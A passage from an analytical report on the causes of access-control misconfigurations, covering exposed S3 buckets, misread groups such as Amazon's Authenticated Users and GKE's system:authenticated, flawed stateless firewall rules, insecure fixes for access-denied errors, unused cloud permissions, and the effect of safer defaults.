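El Yadmani and colleagues traced the owners of 160 of the 215 leaks and wrote to them through CSIRT.global, a volunteer group that reports security problems. Over five months, owners acted on 95 leaks (59%). The researchers take this as evidence that such leaks are largely unintentional. But the owners' actions show more precisely what they thought was wrong:

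| What the owner did | Leaks |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the key only | 33 |
| Closed the file only | 19 |
| Closed the file and cancelled the key | 18 |
| Closed the bucket and the file, and cancelled the key | 19 |
| Closed the bucket and the file | 6 |
| Did nothing | 65 |

Owners closed the bucket in only 25 of the 95 corrected cases. The other 70 buckets stayed open, perhaps because they were supposed to be public and the mistake was what someone had put in them. Counting every response as a sign that the bucket was public by mistake would give a rate of 59%, while counting only closed buckets gives 16%. Both figures cover only buckets already known to contain a working secret, so neither can be applied to public buckets in general.

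An owner's inaction after a warning doesn't prove intention either. The message may have gone to a junk folder or to a company that no longer existed, or the key may have been bait. Some owners try to fix the problem and fail. One start-up that the *Stratosphere* team contacted about customers' receipts and CVs replied that it had solved the problem, but it had only hidden the list of files, and anyone with a file's exact address could still reach it. A government body closed a file that held a working key to 230 buckets, but six days later the file was public again. El Yadmani and colleagues suspect that an automatic process had put it back with the old permissions.

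### Figures since 2021

El Yadmani and colleagues' study covers 453,296 open buckets as of 19 January 2024. Amazon hosted 316,180 of them, Google 74,132, Microsoft 55,846 and DigitalOcean 7,138. We can't calculate what share of all buckets are open, because the data come from GrayhatWarfare, which indexes open buckets, and nobody outside the four companies knows how many private ones exist.

The counts also can't show a trend. GrayhatWarfare listed 647,673 open buckets in July 2023 and 416,693 in September. Some owners probably closed theirs, but the company also removes entries on request, and its search coverage may change. GrayhatWarfare sells access to its index, so it has a reason to make the index as large as possible.

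None of these studies gives a rate for 2025 or 2026, and the older percentages are a poor substitute because all three scans took place before April 2023, when Amazon began to block public access to new buckets by default. El Yadmani and colleagues argue that the change was probably insufficient, because many buckets with private information were still open nine months later. But the new default didn't apply to existing buckets, so those buckets may have been created before the change.

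A current rate would have to come from someone who can see private buckets as well as public ones. Amazon can, and so can companies that sell cloud monitoring software, because their customers give them access. These companies can count every bucket in an account and calculate each one's effective access. Their figures would cover only customers who pay for monitoring, who might be more careful than other owners or have more to worry about. But the companies could also ask customers which buckets they meant to be public, which isn't possible with an outside scan.

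## Rules that cover more than their author thinks

An outside scan can show that a bucket is open but seldom why. Some ACLs contain a clue because they grant access to a group whose name is easy to misread. An owner who misreads the name makes a scope error, granting access to more people than intended.

### Amazon's "Authenticated Users" group

Anyone can join S3's Authenticated Users group by opening a free AWS account, though the name suggests a company's own staff. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets*, a blog post by a company that sells software for finding exposed systems, gives the example of an owner who wants colleagues to view the documents in a new bucket and so gives Authenticated Users read access. The team then uses the bucket for weeks without trouble.

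The owner's everyday experience fits the wrong belief almost perfectly:

| Who asks for the files | What the owner expects | What S3 does |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague signed in to the company's account | Allows it | Allows it |
| A stranger who has not signed in | Refuses | Refuses |
| A stranger signed in to a personal AWS account | Refuses | Allows it |

A careful owner might open the bucket's address in a browser without signing in, see "Access Denied", and conclude that the bucket is private. Only a test from an unrelated AWS account would reveal the mistake, and an owner who thinks the group includes only colleagues has no reason to run one.

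### The Dow Jones exposure

On 30 May 2017 Chris Vickery, a researcher at the security company UpGuard, found a cloud storage bucket named "dj-skynet" that belonged to Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. Its settings let any "Authenticated User" download the data, according to UpGuard's *Cloud Leak* (2017). Vickery began downloading the contents on 1 June, and Dow Jones secured the bucket on 6 June.

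The files held subscribers' names, home and email addresses, account details and the last four digits of their credit cards. Dow Jones confirmed that 2.2 million customers were affected. UpGuard estimated as many as four million but accepted that duplicate subscriptions might explain some of the difference. The bucket also held 1.6 million entries from a database that banks use to check customers for links to money laundering and corruption. UpGuard did not know whether anyone else had found the files.

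In ITPro's *Two million Dow Jones customer details exposed via cloud*, a Dow Jones spokesperson said an internal error had over-exposed the data on Amazon's cloud, "not the open internet". The distinction is technically correct, since S3 would have refused visitors who had not signed in, but it offered customers little protection because AWS already had more than a million users and new users could join for free.

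The statement shows that Dow Jones did not mean to give this access, but it doesn't show what the person who chose the setting believed. That person may have thought the group meant Dow Jones staff, which would be a scope error, or may have picked the wrong entry from a list, which would be a slip. An employee may also have opened the bucket on purpose to share files with a contractor, without telling the managers who later called it an error. UpGuard blamed "process error" and did not report a reason for the setting. A scope error seems the most likely explanation because the group's name is easy to misread that way, but this is an inference from the setting alone.

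Later that year Amazon emailed the administrator of every AWS account that had publicly accessible buckets, according to *Insecure AWS S3 buckets* (2018), a blog post by the Australian computer security team AusCERT. The passage it quotes warns about buckets with "world read access". If an owner believed that Authenticated Users meant their colleagues, they could have thought the warning didn't apply to their bucket.

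### How often owners granted access to the group

The 2018 scan of S3 provides the only count of these grants among the studies discussed here. Continella and colleagues could read the ACLs of 13,046 of the 240,461 buckets they found, and 1,647 of those ACLs (12.6%) gave Authenticated Users some kind of permission. They also counted the buckets whose ACL a stranger could rewrite:

- in 3,446 buckets, either the anonymous public or any AWS user could rewrite the ACL;
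- in 3,415 buckets, the anonymous public could.

Only 31 buckets, or 0.2% of those with a readable ACL, let the group but not the anonymous public rewrite the ACL. In almost every other bucket where strangers could rewrite the ACL, the owner had given everyone that permission, so confusion about the group can't explain the exposure.

The figure of 31 is a poor measure of how often owners misread the group's name, because the scan requested each ACL without signing in. S3 shows an ACL to an anonymous visitor only if the owner has given All Users permission to read it. An owner who grants access to Authenticated Users to keep the public out will normally give All Users nothing, so the scan would be refused both the file list and the ACL and would record the bucket as private. The Dow Jones bucket would also have looked private unless it had other public grants. The 13,046 readable ACLs therefore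 leave out most owners who trusted the group to protect their files.

The count of 31 also covers only one permission, the right to change the ACL. Someone sharing documents with colleagues would be more likely to grant read access. Continella and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,647 buckets let the group read files that the anonymous public could not. The scan didn't read the separate ACLs that owners can attach to individual files.

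Some of the 1,647 grants may have been harmless because the bucket was already open to everyone, and others may have been intended to give every AWS customer access. Continella and colleagues suspected that the number was low because AWS's web console did not make the group easy to select. If they were right, the console's design kept the error rate down in 2018, and a redesign could change the rate.

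The scan therefore shows only that at least 0.7% of the buckets it found gave the group some permission. Nobody knows how many of those buckets' owners had misunderstood the group's name.

### The "system:authenticated" group in Google Kubernetes Engine

Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, has a group with a similar name, system:authenticated. It includes everyone who signs in successfully. Administrators control access by binding a role, which is a list of permitted actions, to a user or a group. A role bound to system:authenticated therefore applies to anyone who can sign in.

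When a company runs a cluster (a set of machines managed by Kubernetes) on its own equipment, usually only the people and programs it has registered can sign in. In January 2024 Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, reported that Amazon's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services also limit sign-in to defined users, while Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) accepts any Google account. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* states that GKE's group for signed-in users includes all Gmail accounts. In practice, it adds, this group isn't meaningfully different from the group for people who have not signed in, because anyone can create a Google account.

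An administrator who understands the system:authenticated group correctly on one cluster can therefore misunderstand it on another. Suppose a company runs its own cluster and lets the group read the error logs so that any employee can investigate a fault. If it then moves the cluster to GKE and copies the binding unchanged, everyone with a Gmail account can read the logs. Orca Security says administrators are especially likely to make this mistake during such moves.

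Google chose this design because its customers can give any Google account a role in a cloud project, so any account might be a legitimate user of a cluster. GKE establishes who a person is, then relies on the bindings to decide what that person may do. By default the group gets only a few roles, which give access to information that Kubernetes treats as safe to share.

Orca Security scanned about 250,000 GKE clusters in a week and found custom roles bound to the group in 1,300 of them, or 0.5%. In 108 clusters, about one in 2,300 of those scanned, anyone with a Google account could take full control, read every stored password and key, or change or delete resources throughout the cluster. The scanned clusters came from a known range of network addresses and were only 2% of all GKE clusters by Orca Security's estimate, so the rate elsewhere could be different.

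Orca Security attributed the bindings to a "likely widespread" misconception but did not report asking any administrators what they believed. Some of the bindings were certainly deliberate. The Stack's *A NASDAQ-listed firm left its Kubernetes clusters perilously exposed* quotes Google's explanation that several products, including the Rancher dashboard and Bitnami's sealed secrets, bind roles to these built-in groups on purpose. The products' makers had confirmed to Google that the bindings worked as intended.

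Google also described the problem differently. In its advisory of 19 January, which The Record quotes, it said that the bindings "violate the principle of least privilege", the rule that people should get only the access they need. That description fits an over-grant, while Orca Security's fits a scope error, and a single binding can be both. An administrator who lets every signed-in user read every password in the cluster has granted too much access even if those users are all colleagues. If the administrator also wrongly believes that outsiders can't sign in, correcting that mistake would keep outsiders out but leave every colleague with access to the passwords.

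Google said the group was working as intended and did not change its membership. From GKE version 1.28, it blocked new bindings that would give the group full control of a cluster, and it emailed customers whose clusters already had bindings to the group. Orca Security pointed out that administrators could still bind many other powerful roles. Starting with a release of 1.30.1, GKE includes an optional setting that disables all non-default bindings to the group. An auditor can also look for these bindings without knowing what the administrator wanted. Tenable's audit check *4.1.10 Avoid non-default bindings to system:authenticated* accepts only three default bindings.

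### Firewalls that mistake strangers for replies

A rule's author can misjudge which packets it covers as well as which people. One of the stateless web-browsing rules described earlier is meant to admit replies from websites, but it also admits any packet made to look like a reply.

In a 2025 study, Deng and colleagues measured how many machines on the internet are exposed in this way. They could not read the firewalls' rules, so they inferred the flaw from how machines responded to traffic. In August 2024 they checked 15 common services across IPv4, the older and smaller of the internet's two address systems, from observation points in five countries. For each service they looked for machines that refused ordinary connections from outside but accepted traffic that resembled a reply from a website or a name-lookup server. The firewall in front of such a machine was evidently letting in unsolicited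 traffic as if it were a reply.

A lost packet or a machine that had briefly gone offline could produce the same pattern. The team therefore repeated the ordinary connections and removed every machine that answered, until fewer than 1% of the remaining machines answered. It then checked that each machine was running the service in question.

The scan found 2,488,958 exposed services at 2,147,229 addresses. They belonged to 15,837 separately run networks. The table compares some of them with the number of services of the same kind that anyone can reach normally:

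| Service | Exposed only through the flaw | As a share of openly reachable services |
|---|---|---|
| Clock synchronisation (NTP) | 824,389 | 12.60% |
| Remote control of server hardware (IPMI) | 4,242 | 7.12% |
| Internet name lookups (DNS) | 334,358 | 6.32% |
| Remote login (SSH) | 234,984 | 0.93% |
| Windows remote desktop | 7,931 | 0.23% |
| Unencrypted websites (HTTP) | 222,539 | 0.14% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 12.60%", applies only to clock synchronisation. Across all services, the flaw adds about 0.6% to the number that an outsider can reach. Both percentages are relative to the number of open services, and nobody counted the firewalls, so neither is an error rate for firewalls. A provider that puts one flawed rule in front of all its customers can expose thousands of machines. Of the affected networks, 202 (1.3%) contained 83% of the exposed machines, and a single Italian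 internet provider had more than a tenth of those machines. The number of flawed rules may therefore be far smaller than two million. But the scan covered only two of the many kinds of reply that a rule might admit, so it missed some flawed firewalls.

Most of the exposed services were ones their owners would not knowingly publish. Of the exposed encrypted websites, 89% had certificates with internal names, such as private addresses, compared with 15% of a sample of openly reachable ones. Among exposed MongoDB databases, 30% required no login, compared with 8% of the public sample. Deng and colleagues think that administrators relied on the firewall and took less care with the services behind it. Old internal equipment might be neglected even without a firewall, but either way its owners probably did not mean strangers to reach it.

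They also set up decoy machines behind deliberately flawed rules for four months and saw no sign that attackers were exploiting the flaw on a large scale. Few of the owners would therefore have learned of the error from an attack.

### What the firewalls' owners replied

Deng and colleagues emailed a contact at each of the 15,837 networks, with a list of the affected machines and advice on fixing the rules. They received replies from 290 networks, or under 2%. (The paper's introduction gives 173, perhaps an earlier count.) Some replies explained the cause, most often that someone had carelessly written a flawed stateless rule. The paper doesn't give a number for each cause, and "carelessness" could describe either a slip, where the administrator knew that senders choose their own source ports but didn't think of it when writing the rule, or a scope error, where the administrator never knew.

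One owner knowingly kept the opening. A software bug prevented the owner's Cisco firewall from checking the markers that distinguish a new connection from a reply, so only the broad rule worked. An outside scan would count that rule as a misconfiguration.

Other affected owners had not written the rule themselves. Oracle's cloud service supplied ready-made Ubuntu Linux systems with a rule that admitted any packet resembling a reply from a time server. Oracle removed the rule after the researchers reported it. The researchers also found a similar fault in 10,890 home routers that Linksys made for customers of one British internet provider. For the customers this was an unsafe default, although whoever wrote the rule had probably made a scope error. Deng and colleagues add that flawed rules for name lookups and clock synchronisation are often the most popular answers on question-and-answer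 websites, so some administrators probably copied the error from there.

The emails had little effect on the worst-affected networks. Across the 202 largest, the number of exposed machines fell by 4.7% in the first two weeks and by 0.6% in the next two. Only 11 of the 202 reduced theirs by more than 90%. Deng and colleagues suspect that customers manage most of these machines, so the people who received the emails could not change the rules.

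### Names that cover both sides of a firewall

Firewall administrators make the same kind of error with their own labels. In his 2004 audit, for example, Wool found objects that spanned more than one network zone and rules with "Any" as the destination.

Suppose a company gives the name "Company machines" to all addresses from 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255, and an administrator writes a rule that accepts connections from Company machines to the payroll server. The administrator is thinking of employees' desktop computers, but the rule also covers the company's public web servers in the DMZ, whose addresses begin with 10.20. An intruder who takes over a web server can then connect to the payroll server.

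As with Authenticated Users, the administrator trusted a name without checking what it included. Here the company defines the name, and its meaning can change without anyone editing the rule. If the web servers were on the office network when someone first defined the set, all its addresses would have been on the same side of the firewall. The definition would have been sound until the servers moved to the DMZ and the set began to span more than one zone.

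"Any" covers every address. An administrator who means only the internet can instead define and use a set that contains only outside addresses. Deny rules for the DMZ and the other networks also work, but on a first-match firewall, putting them below the "Any" rule is a precedence error, because the firewall applies the "Any" rule first.

### Telling a scope error from a precedence error

If a request that the author wanted to allow and one that the author wanted to refuse match exactly the same rules, the mistake isn't a precedence error, because neither reordering the rules nor changing how the system chooses between them can separate the two requests. For example, a genuine reply from a website and a stranger's packet that imitates one both match the rule for replies and the closing rule that discards everything. First-match admits both packets, and deny-overrides blocks both.

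In the MyDoom.A example, by contrast, traffic to port 3127 matches both the broad accept rule and the narrow deny rule, while ordinary traffic matches only the accept rule. If deny rules overrode accept rules, the firewall would have done what the administrator wanted, so a misunderstanding of rule precedence is a plausible cause.

Programs that search for conflicting rules are also of little use against scope errors. If the Dow Jones bucket had a single grant, to Authenticated Users, there was no other grant for it to conflict with. The flawed rule for replies does conflict with the closing rule that discards everything, but so does every correct accept rule above the closing rule, so that conflict doesn't identify the flawed one.

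Some mistakes can be described as either scope errors or precedence errors. In the earlier example of a bucket that holds both a website and internal reports, one statement let everyone read every file, and a second let the company's own account read the reports folder. A stranger's request for a report matches only the first statement, so strictly the author made a scope error, by thinking that a grant to the company also shuts out everyone else. But the author might well describe the same belief as "the statement about the reports folder wins in the reports folder", which sounds like a precedence error. A study that counts causes has to choose a category for such answers, and its choice affects the share of errors it attributes to precedence.

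The employee who can't reach the budget file from home is another ambiguous case, because two different mistakes could produce the same rules and the same complaint. A deny statement blocks all requests from outside the office, and the employee's own policy allows everything. The administrator may have forgotten that "outside the office" includes staff at home, or may have expected the employee's policy to override the deny statement.

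A researcher could tell these two errors apart with two questions. First, the researcher would show the administrator only the deny statement and ask whether it applies to an employee at home. An administrator who says no has misjudged its scope. If the administrator says yes, the researcher would add the employee's policy and ask whether the employee can open the file. An administrator who says yes again has misunderstood precedence.

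## Broad access granted on purpose

Some administrators know whom a rule covers and which rule takes effect, and still grant more access than is safe or needed. A researcher can identify these cases by showing the rule's author the effective access and asking whether they intended it.

A policy's author who is asked whether broad access was intended may learn only from the question how broad the access is, decide that it does no harm, and say yes. That answer would be misleading, because the author originally misread the policy and only later accepted the result. A careful researcher would first ask the author to describe who has access, then show them who actually does.

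No study of administrators appears to have run this test in full. The closest ones either observe how people fix a refused request or ask them why errors happen.

### Fixing an "access denied" error

Many broad rules begin when a user complains about an "access denied" message. The administrator then has to change the rules to let in that user and nobody else. Xu, Naing and colleagues found in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (2017) that administrators often grant too much access when they do this, creating a security misconfiguration. Many of these errors happened because administrators changed one setting after another until the request succeeded.

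*Multiview*, a later paper by Shen, Shan and Zhou that has one author in common with the first, reports a share of 38.1% of cases. The rate is per complaint, so it doesn't apply to rules that administrators write from scratch, when nobody is waiting for access.

The best-known example of a careless fix is setting mode 777 on Linux. Each file and folder has separate permissions for its owner, for a group and for everyone else. Reading counts as 4, writing as 2 and executing as 1, so 777 gives all three permissions to everyone with an account on the machine. To open a web page, the web server needs execute permission on every folder above the file and read permission on the file itself. If one folder lacks execute permission, the right fix is to grant it to the web server on that folder. Many online answers instead recommend setting 777 on everything below the home folder. The Apache web server's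 help page *(13) Permission Denied* warns administrators never to do this, even "just to test". In another forum thread that Shen and colleagues cite, the answer with the most votes was to switch off Apache's access control altogether.

Shen and colleagues gave 20 volunteers (11 professionals and 9 computer science graduate students) five problems based on real complaints. The volunteers worked on a virtual machine, could search the web, and had up to 30 minutes per problem. For each problem, half of them had a report from the researchers' program, Multiview. The report identified the rules that denied access, listed several possible changes, and showed what other access each change would allow. A security expert then judged whether each fix was safe in the situation described.

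| Why the user couldn't get in | Insecure fixes without the report | Insecure fixes with the report |
|---|---|---|
| The user was in the wrong Linux group | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The web server couldn't pass through a folder | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The web server's rules admitted only another group | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| The user's network address was on a blocklist by mistake | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
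| The rules used the wrong logical operators | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All five problems | 22 of 50 (44%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |

In the third problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's applications to a graduate school, but only admissions officers could open them. Four people without the report added the volunteer to the officers' group, which also gave the volunteer access to sensitive files in other folders, such as financial records. Two gave all students access. Two others misdiagnosed the problem and loosened the permissions on the folder itself.

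Some of these fixes may not have been over-grants. The participants who put the volunteer in the officers' group did so on purpose, but they may not have known that officers could read financial records, in which case they made a scope error. In the second problem, three people copied a forum command that let every user of the machine pass through the folders, and they may not have understood it. The expert judged the results, and the paper doesn't report what the participants believed.

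The 44% also comes from only 50 attempts, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The true margin is wider because each person made two or three of the attempts.

### Operators' own explanations

Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, asked people who run computer systems why errors happen. They interviewed six operators by online chat, then surveyed 221 current and former operators in July and August 2017. Nearly half of the respondents worked in Germany. The respondents volunteered through industry mailing lists, blogs and social media, so they were probably more engaged than the average operator.

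At first, 76.9% admitted to having made an error that affected security. The figure rose to 88.7% when the survey listed specific errors, such as faulty firewall settings or incorrect permissions. The operators also said which factors had contributed to errors they had come across:

| Factor | Share of operators who had come across it |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 78.7% |
| One person with sole responsibility | 76.9% |
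| Lack of experience | 75.6% |
| Insufficient quality assurance | 73.3% |
| Unqualified leadership | 39.4% |
| Financial decisions | 30.8% |

Time pressure ranked third among the 11 workplace factors, after sole responsibility and insufficient quality assurance. Some operators also complained that nobody was specifically responsible for security.

These are percentages of operators, so they don't show what share of errors had each cause. An operator who had seen 20 errors, only one of them due to missing knowledge, could select that factor and several others. The survey also covered late software updates, weak passwords and faulty scripts, and it doesn't list the reasons for excessive access separately.

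The interviews are more informative about motives. The leader of a database team told Dietrich and colleagues that with a new system, "getting it working is usually more important" than finding out which settings make it secure. Opening everything for that reason is an over-grant. Another interviewee mentioned online tutorials that recommend mode 777 and said that nobody with enough experience would follow them.

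A network engineer described misconfiguring a firewall and exposing many of a hospital's internal systems. He blamed his inexperience, a lack of training and a manager who expected staff to work things out for themselves. He didn't say which rule was wrong, and those causes could explain opening too much on purpose, misreading what a rule covered or putting the rules in the wrong order.

"Lack of knowledge" can therefore cover several causes. An administrator who sets mode 777 without knowing that it lets other users change the file has made a scope error. One who knows this but doesn't know the command for a narrower permission has made an over-grant.

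An Internet Society article on a study of online posts about cloud settings lists technical errors, usability failures and insufficient support as the primary causes of error. The list doesn't include granting too much access, but a study of posts would rarely detect it. People post questions when they are stuck, and an administrator who grants everything and sees the system work has no reason to post.

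### Permissions granted and permissions used

Companies that monitor cloud accounts measure excess access by comparing the permissions held by each identity (a person, program or machine) with those it uses. If a backup program has 100 permissions and uses four in three months, 96% are unused.

| Source | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (older) | Permissions in cloud accounts | 1% in use |
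| Sonrai Security | Cloud identities with sensitive permissions | 92% didn't use them in 90 days |
| Oso, 2026 | Workers' permissions in business applications | 4% in use over 90 days |
| Tenable, 2026 | Organisations | 18% have a highly over-privileged role open to Amazon's AI services |

All four companies sell security products, and a large gap helps to sell them. The figures also measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

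Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* gives the most extreme figure. Sonrai Security found that 92% of identities with access to sensitive permissions did not use them, a finding misstated in the title of its report, *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*. If ten programs each hold 20 sensitive permissions and only one program uses one of them, 90% of the programs use none of their sensitive permissions, but 99.5% of the permissions go unused. Machines and programs made up 87% of the idle identities, and people 13%. Sonrai sells software that removes unused permissions, and it took the measurement before AI agents became common in companies' systems.

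Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) is the newest large count, covering 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 per worker. Oso sells software for controlling AI agents' permissions and produced the report with Cyera, another security company. The permissions were for business applications, so they are only indirect evidence about cloud accounts.

Inactive workers account for much of the gap Oso found between the permissions workers held and those they used. Workers who used any of their permissions used 17% of them, according to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*. If 17% is the rate across all their permissions, and the rate for the whole sample is 4%, then these workers held about 4/17, or 24%, of the permissions, and the other 76% belonged to people who used none of theirs in 90 days.

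Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations have at least one overly permissive role that Amazon's AI services can take on. The share with excessive permissions of any kind is probably higher, because this figure covers only those roles.

A permission may go unused for years and still be necessary, such as the right to restore a database from a backup. Sonrai Security reports that companies that lock sensitive permissions by default receive an average of six requests for access in 90 days, which suggests that few of these permissions are needed often. But the figure describes Sonrai's own customers and does not show how many requests staff abandoned.

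Permissions in use can also be too broad. If a program reads one folder but has permission to read the whole bucket, a count of actions will record its read permission as used. Oso's finding that workers opened only 9% of the sensitive data they could access comes closer to measuring this excess.

Neither kind of gap shows that anyone granted the excess on purpose. Sonrai Security says excess permissions arise because staff give new programs broad access before anyone knows what they will need, copy existing roles without checking what they contain, and leave identities in place after projects end. The company reports that 61% of identities are completely dormant and that the people who could explain them have often left.

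### The argument that most exposure is deliberate

As the earlier comparison of blocking errors and openings showed, users complain about too little access and almost never about too much, so administrators get many requests to widen a rule and few to narrow one. A broad rule is also quicker to write than a narrow one.

The measurements are consistent with the view that most people who wrote overly broad rules understood them well enough and chose convenience. Almost 80% of the firewalls in Wool's first audit allowed "Any" service in from outside, and cloud identities use few of the permissions they hold.

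But the argument is about what the policy's author intended, and the measurements show only how broad the access is. They also mix two kinds of exposure. An employee's unused permission to delete files is a risk if someone steals the employee's password, but it doesn't open the files to strangers, as a public bucket does. In a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excessive permissions as a cause. The organisations reported the causes themselves, and some may not have known how the attacker got in.

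Another objection is that someone who meets the test for an over-grant may have opened everything because a narrow rule failed, and that rule may have failed because they misunderstood rule precedence.

### How a precedence error can cause an over-grant

Suppose a firewall uses first-match and contains these rules:

| Position | Source | Destination | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the supplier's network, 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 | payroll server | any | deny |
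| 2 | the company's offices | payroll server | TCP port 443 | accept |
| 3 | any | any | any | deny |

The supplier's technician, at 203.0.113.20, now needs the payroll page on port 443. The administrator believes that a specific rule beats a general one, wherever it stands, and adds a rule between rules 2 and 3. The attempts go as follows:

1. The new rule accepts the technician's machine on port 443. The technician is still blocked.
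2. The administrator guesses that the page needs other ports and widens the rule to every port. The technician is still blocked.
3. The administrator guesses that the technician's address has changed and widens the rule to the supplier's whole network. The technician is still blocked.
4. The administrator deletes rule 1, and the technician gets in.

Write s for "the packet fits rule 1", o for "it fits the rule for the offices" and r for "it fits the new rule". During the first three attempts, the list comes to

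accepted = (not s) and (o or r)

Every version of the new rule covers only packets from the supplier's network to the payroll server, and all of those fit rule 1. Whenever r is true, s is true as well, so widening r cannot help. Once rule 1 is gone, the list comes to

accepted = o or r

By then r covers the supplier's whole network on every port, so anyone at the supplier can reach every service on the payroll server.

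If the administrator had deleted rule 1 right after the first attempt, only the technician would have got in, and only on port 443, because the closing rule would still have blocked everyone else at the supplier. Placing the first version of the new rule above rule 1 would have had the same effect. All the excess access came from the second and third attempts, when the administrator was looking for the fault in the wrong place.

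If asked, the administrator may well say they meant to give the supplier's whole network access, because no narrower version worked. This is an over-grant by the test, and an auditor who saw the final rules would agree, since the rule that blocked the first three attempts is no longer there. But the administrator did try to grant only what was needed, so a message such as "rule 1 blocked this packet" would probably have prevented the error, while advice to keep access narrow would not have.

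In S3, the failed attempts can do harm before anyone removes the deny. In the earlier budget example, the bucket policy allows an outside accountant to read every file but denies requests from outside the office to read the drafts folder. The accountant, working from home, can't open a draft. If the administrator widens the allow statement to cover everyone, the accountant still gets an "Access Denied" error, because the deny overrides any allow, but strangers can now read every file outside the drafts folder. Seeing the same error, the administrator could easily conclude that the change had no effect and leave it in place.

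### How often this happens

Xu and colleagues support part of the objection. They argue that administrators resort to trial and error because software gives them too little information about exactly why it refused a request. Their explanation covers every kind of misunderstanding, including a missing folder permission, so it doesn't show how often precedence was the problem.

Two of the problems set by Shen and colleagues come closer. In one, a user's address was on a blocklist by mistake, so a participant who expected a new allow rule to override the block would have seen it fail. In the other, the existing rules used the wrong logical operators, which in Apache determine whether a request must satisfy all the rules in a group or any one of them. Without the report, participants made insecure fixes in 10 of 20 attempts at these two problems, compared with 12 of 30 at the other three. That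 difference is too small to mean much with so few attempts. The researchers also chose the problems, so these results don't show how often such complaints arise at work.

The volunteers had no manager or customer pressing them for a quick fix, yet 44% of their fixes were insecure without the report, compared with 2% with it. If they had not cared about excess access, a description of the alternatives should have made less difference. But the report also cut the average time to solve a problem by 62%, so it may have worked partly by making the safe fix quicker to find. Convenience and ignorance are hard to separate as causes here, because an administrator who doesn't know why a request failed needs more time to write a narrow rule.

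To tell plain over-grants from broad rules that began with a precedence error, a researcher would have to ask whoever wrote the rule what they tried first and why they think it failed. The rule is a plain over-grant if they never tried anything narrower, but it may have begun with a precedence error if they tried a narrow rule and still can't say which rule blocked it.

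## Defaults, upgrades and leftover rules

Access can also exist without anyone having decided to grant it, through an unsafe default or a sound rule that is no longer needed. Suppose a firewall lets a supplier reach a payroll server at 10.0.5.9. If the company retires the server and two years later a technician gives its address to a new machine that holds personnel files, the old rule lets the supplier reach those files.

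The rule in this example was right when it was written, so its author made none of the five errors described earlier. Nobody misunderstood rule order or wanted the supplier to see the files, and advice about precedence or narrow grants would not have helped.

### New defaults in Check Point firewalls

Check Point improved several defaults in version 4.1 of FireWall-1, and Wool's first audit included firewalls running versions from before and after the change. According to *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, version 4.1 left off by default the three checkboxes that had let name lookups and diagnostic messages through. Its new setup wizard also wrote a stealth rule and a rule that dropped all Windows file-sharing traffic. An administrator who used the wizard and kept the defaults would avoid five of the 12 errors.

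The eight firewalls on older versions had 9.63 errors on average, and the 29 on version 4.1 or its successor had 7.17. The difference of 2.46 is about half the five-error drop Wool had hoped for.

A drop of five was possible only if every older firewall had all five errors. The smallest possible drop can be worked out from the averages. Only seven of the 12 errors lie outside the five, so the older firewalls must have had at least

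9.63 − 7 = 2.63

of the five on average. If the new version had eliminated all five and left the others equally common, the average would have fallen by between 2.63 and 5. The actual fall was slightly smaller, so some of the newer firewalls probably still had errors that the new defaults were meant to prevent.

Wool's explanation is that many owners had upgraded. The new defaults applied only to new installations and to policies written from scratch. Upgrading from version 4.0 converted the old rule set and kept its insecure settings.

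An upgrade can also mislead an auditor about the cause of an error. On a version 4.1 firewall, a ticked checkbox for name lookups may be an unsafe default left over from an earlier version, but it looks like the administrator's choice because it differs from the manufacturer's 4.1 default. To recognise the old default, the auditor has to know which version the firewall started with.

The comparison is weak evidence because it includes only eight older firewalls. Wool doesn't report which errors became rarer, and companies that keep their software current may also be more careful about their rules.

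In his second audit, Wool found no effect of software version among either the Check Point or the Cisco firewalls. He argues that the first audit found a trend because eight of its 12 errors depended on global options, while all 36 errors in the second depended on rules that administrators write. (The count of eight is hard to reconcile with the first article, which describes three errors as checkboxes and two as avoidable with the wizard.) Neither manufacturer had changed how its rules worked, so a newer version did not help administrators write better ones. The groups were again small, with four firewalls on the oldest Check Point version and three on the newest, so the audit could have missed a modest effect. But the two results are compatible, because good defaults protect administrators who leave them unchanged and have no effect on the rules that administrators write.

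### Amazon's change of April 2023

In December 2022, AWS announced the current defaults for new buckets, which block public access and switch off ACLs (AWS, 2022). According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets created through the web console already had these settings. The change extended them to buckets created with programs, command-line tools or templates, and was in force in every region by 27 April 2023.

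If someone now mistakenly adds a public statement to a new bucket's policy, S3 rejects it with an "Access Denied" error. Removing the block is a separate step that requires its own permission. With ACLs off, a grant to the Authenticated Users group also has no effect. The default therefore protects against slips and scope errors, but less well against over-grants, because an owner who wants to get rid of the error can remove the block.

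AWS's security guidance page *ACCT.08* warns that owners of buckets created before 28 April 2023 can still make them public by mistake.

Four years earlier, Amazon's public position had been that no simple fix existed. Ian Massingham, then a director at AWS, told Scammell in *Mending Leaky Buckets* that Amazon would have flipped a switch to remove the problem if there had been one. Some customers used public buckets to run websites or games, which would have broken if Amazon had made every existing bucket private. Massingham favoured educating customers, but said that, with hindsight, Amazon would probably have created separate public and private versions of S3.

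The 2023 change is consistent with his argument, since Amazon left existing buckets alone. But the argument never applied to new buckets, and Amazon had offered the block since 2018. Protecting only new buckets leaves old exposures in place. A default for new buckets would not have closed one that Scammell mentions, which belonged to the British travel company Teletext Holidays, held 212,000 recorded customer calls and had been open since 2016.

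### Looking for an effect on exposure

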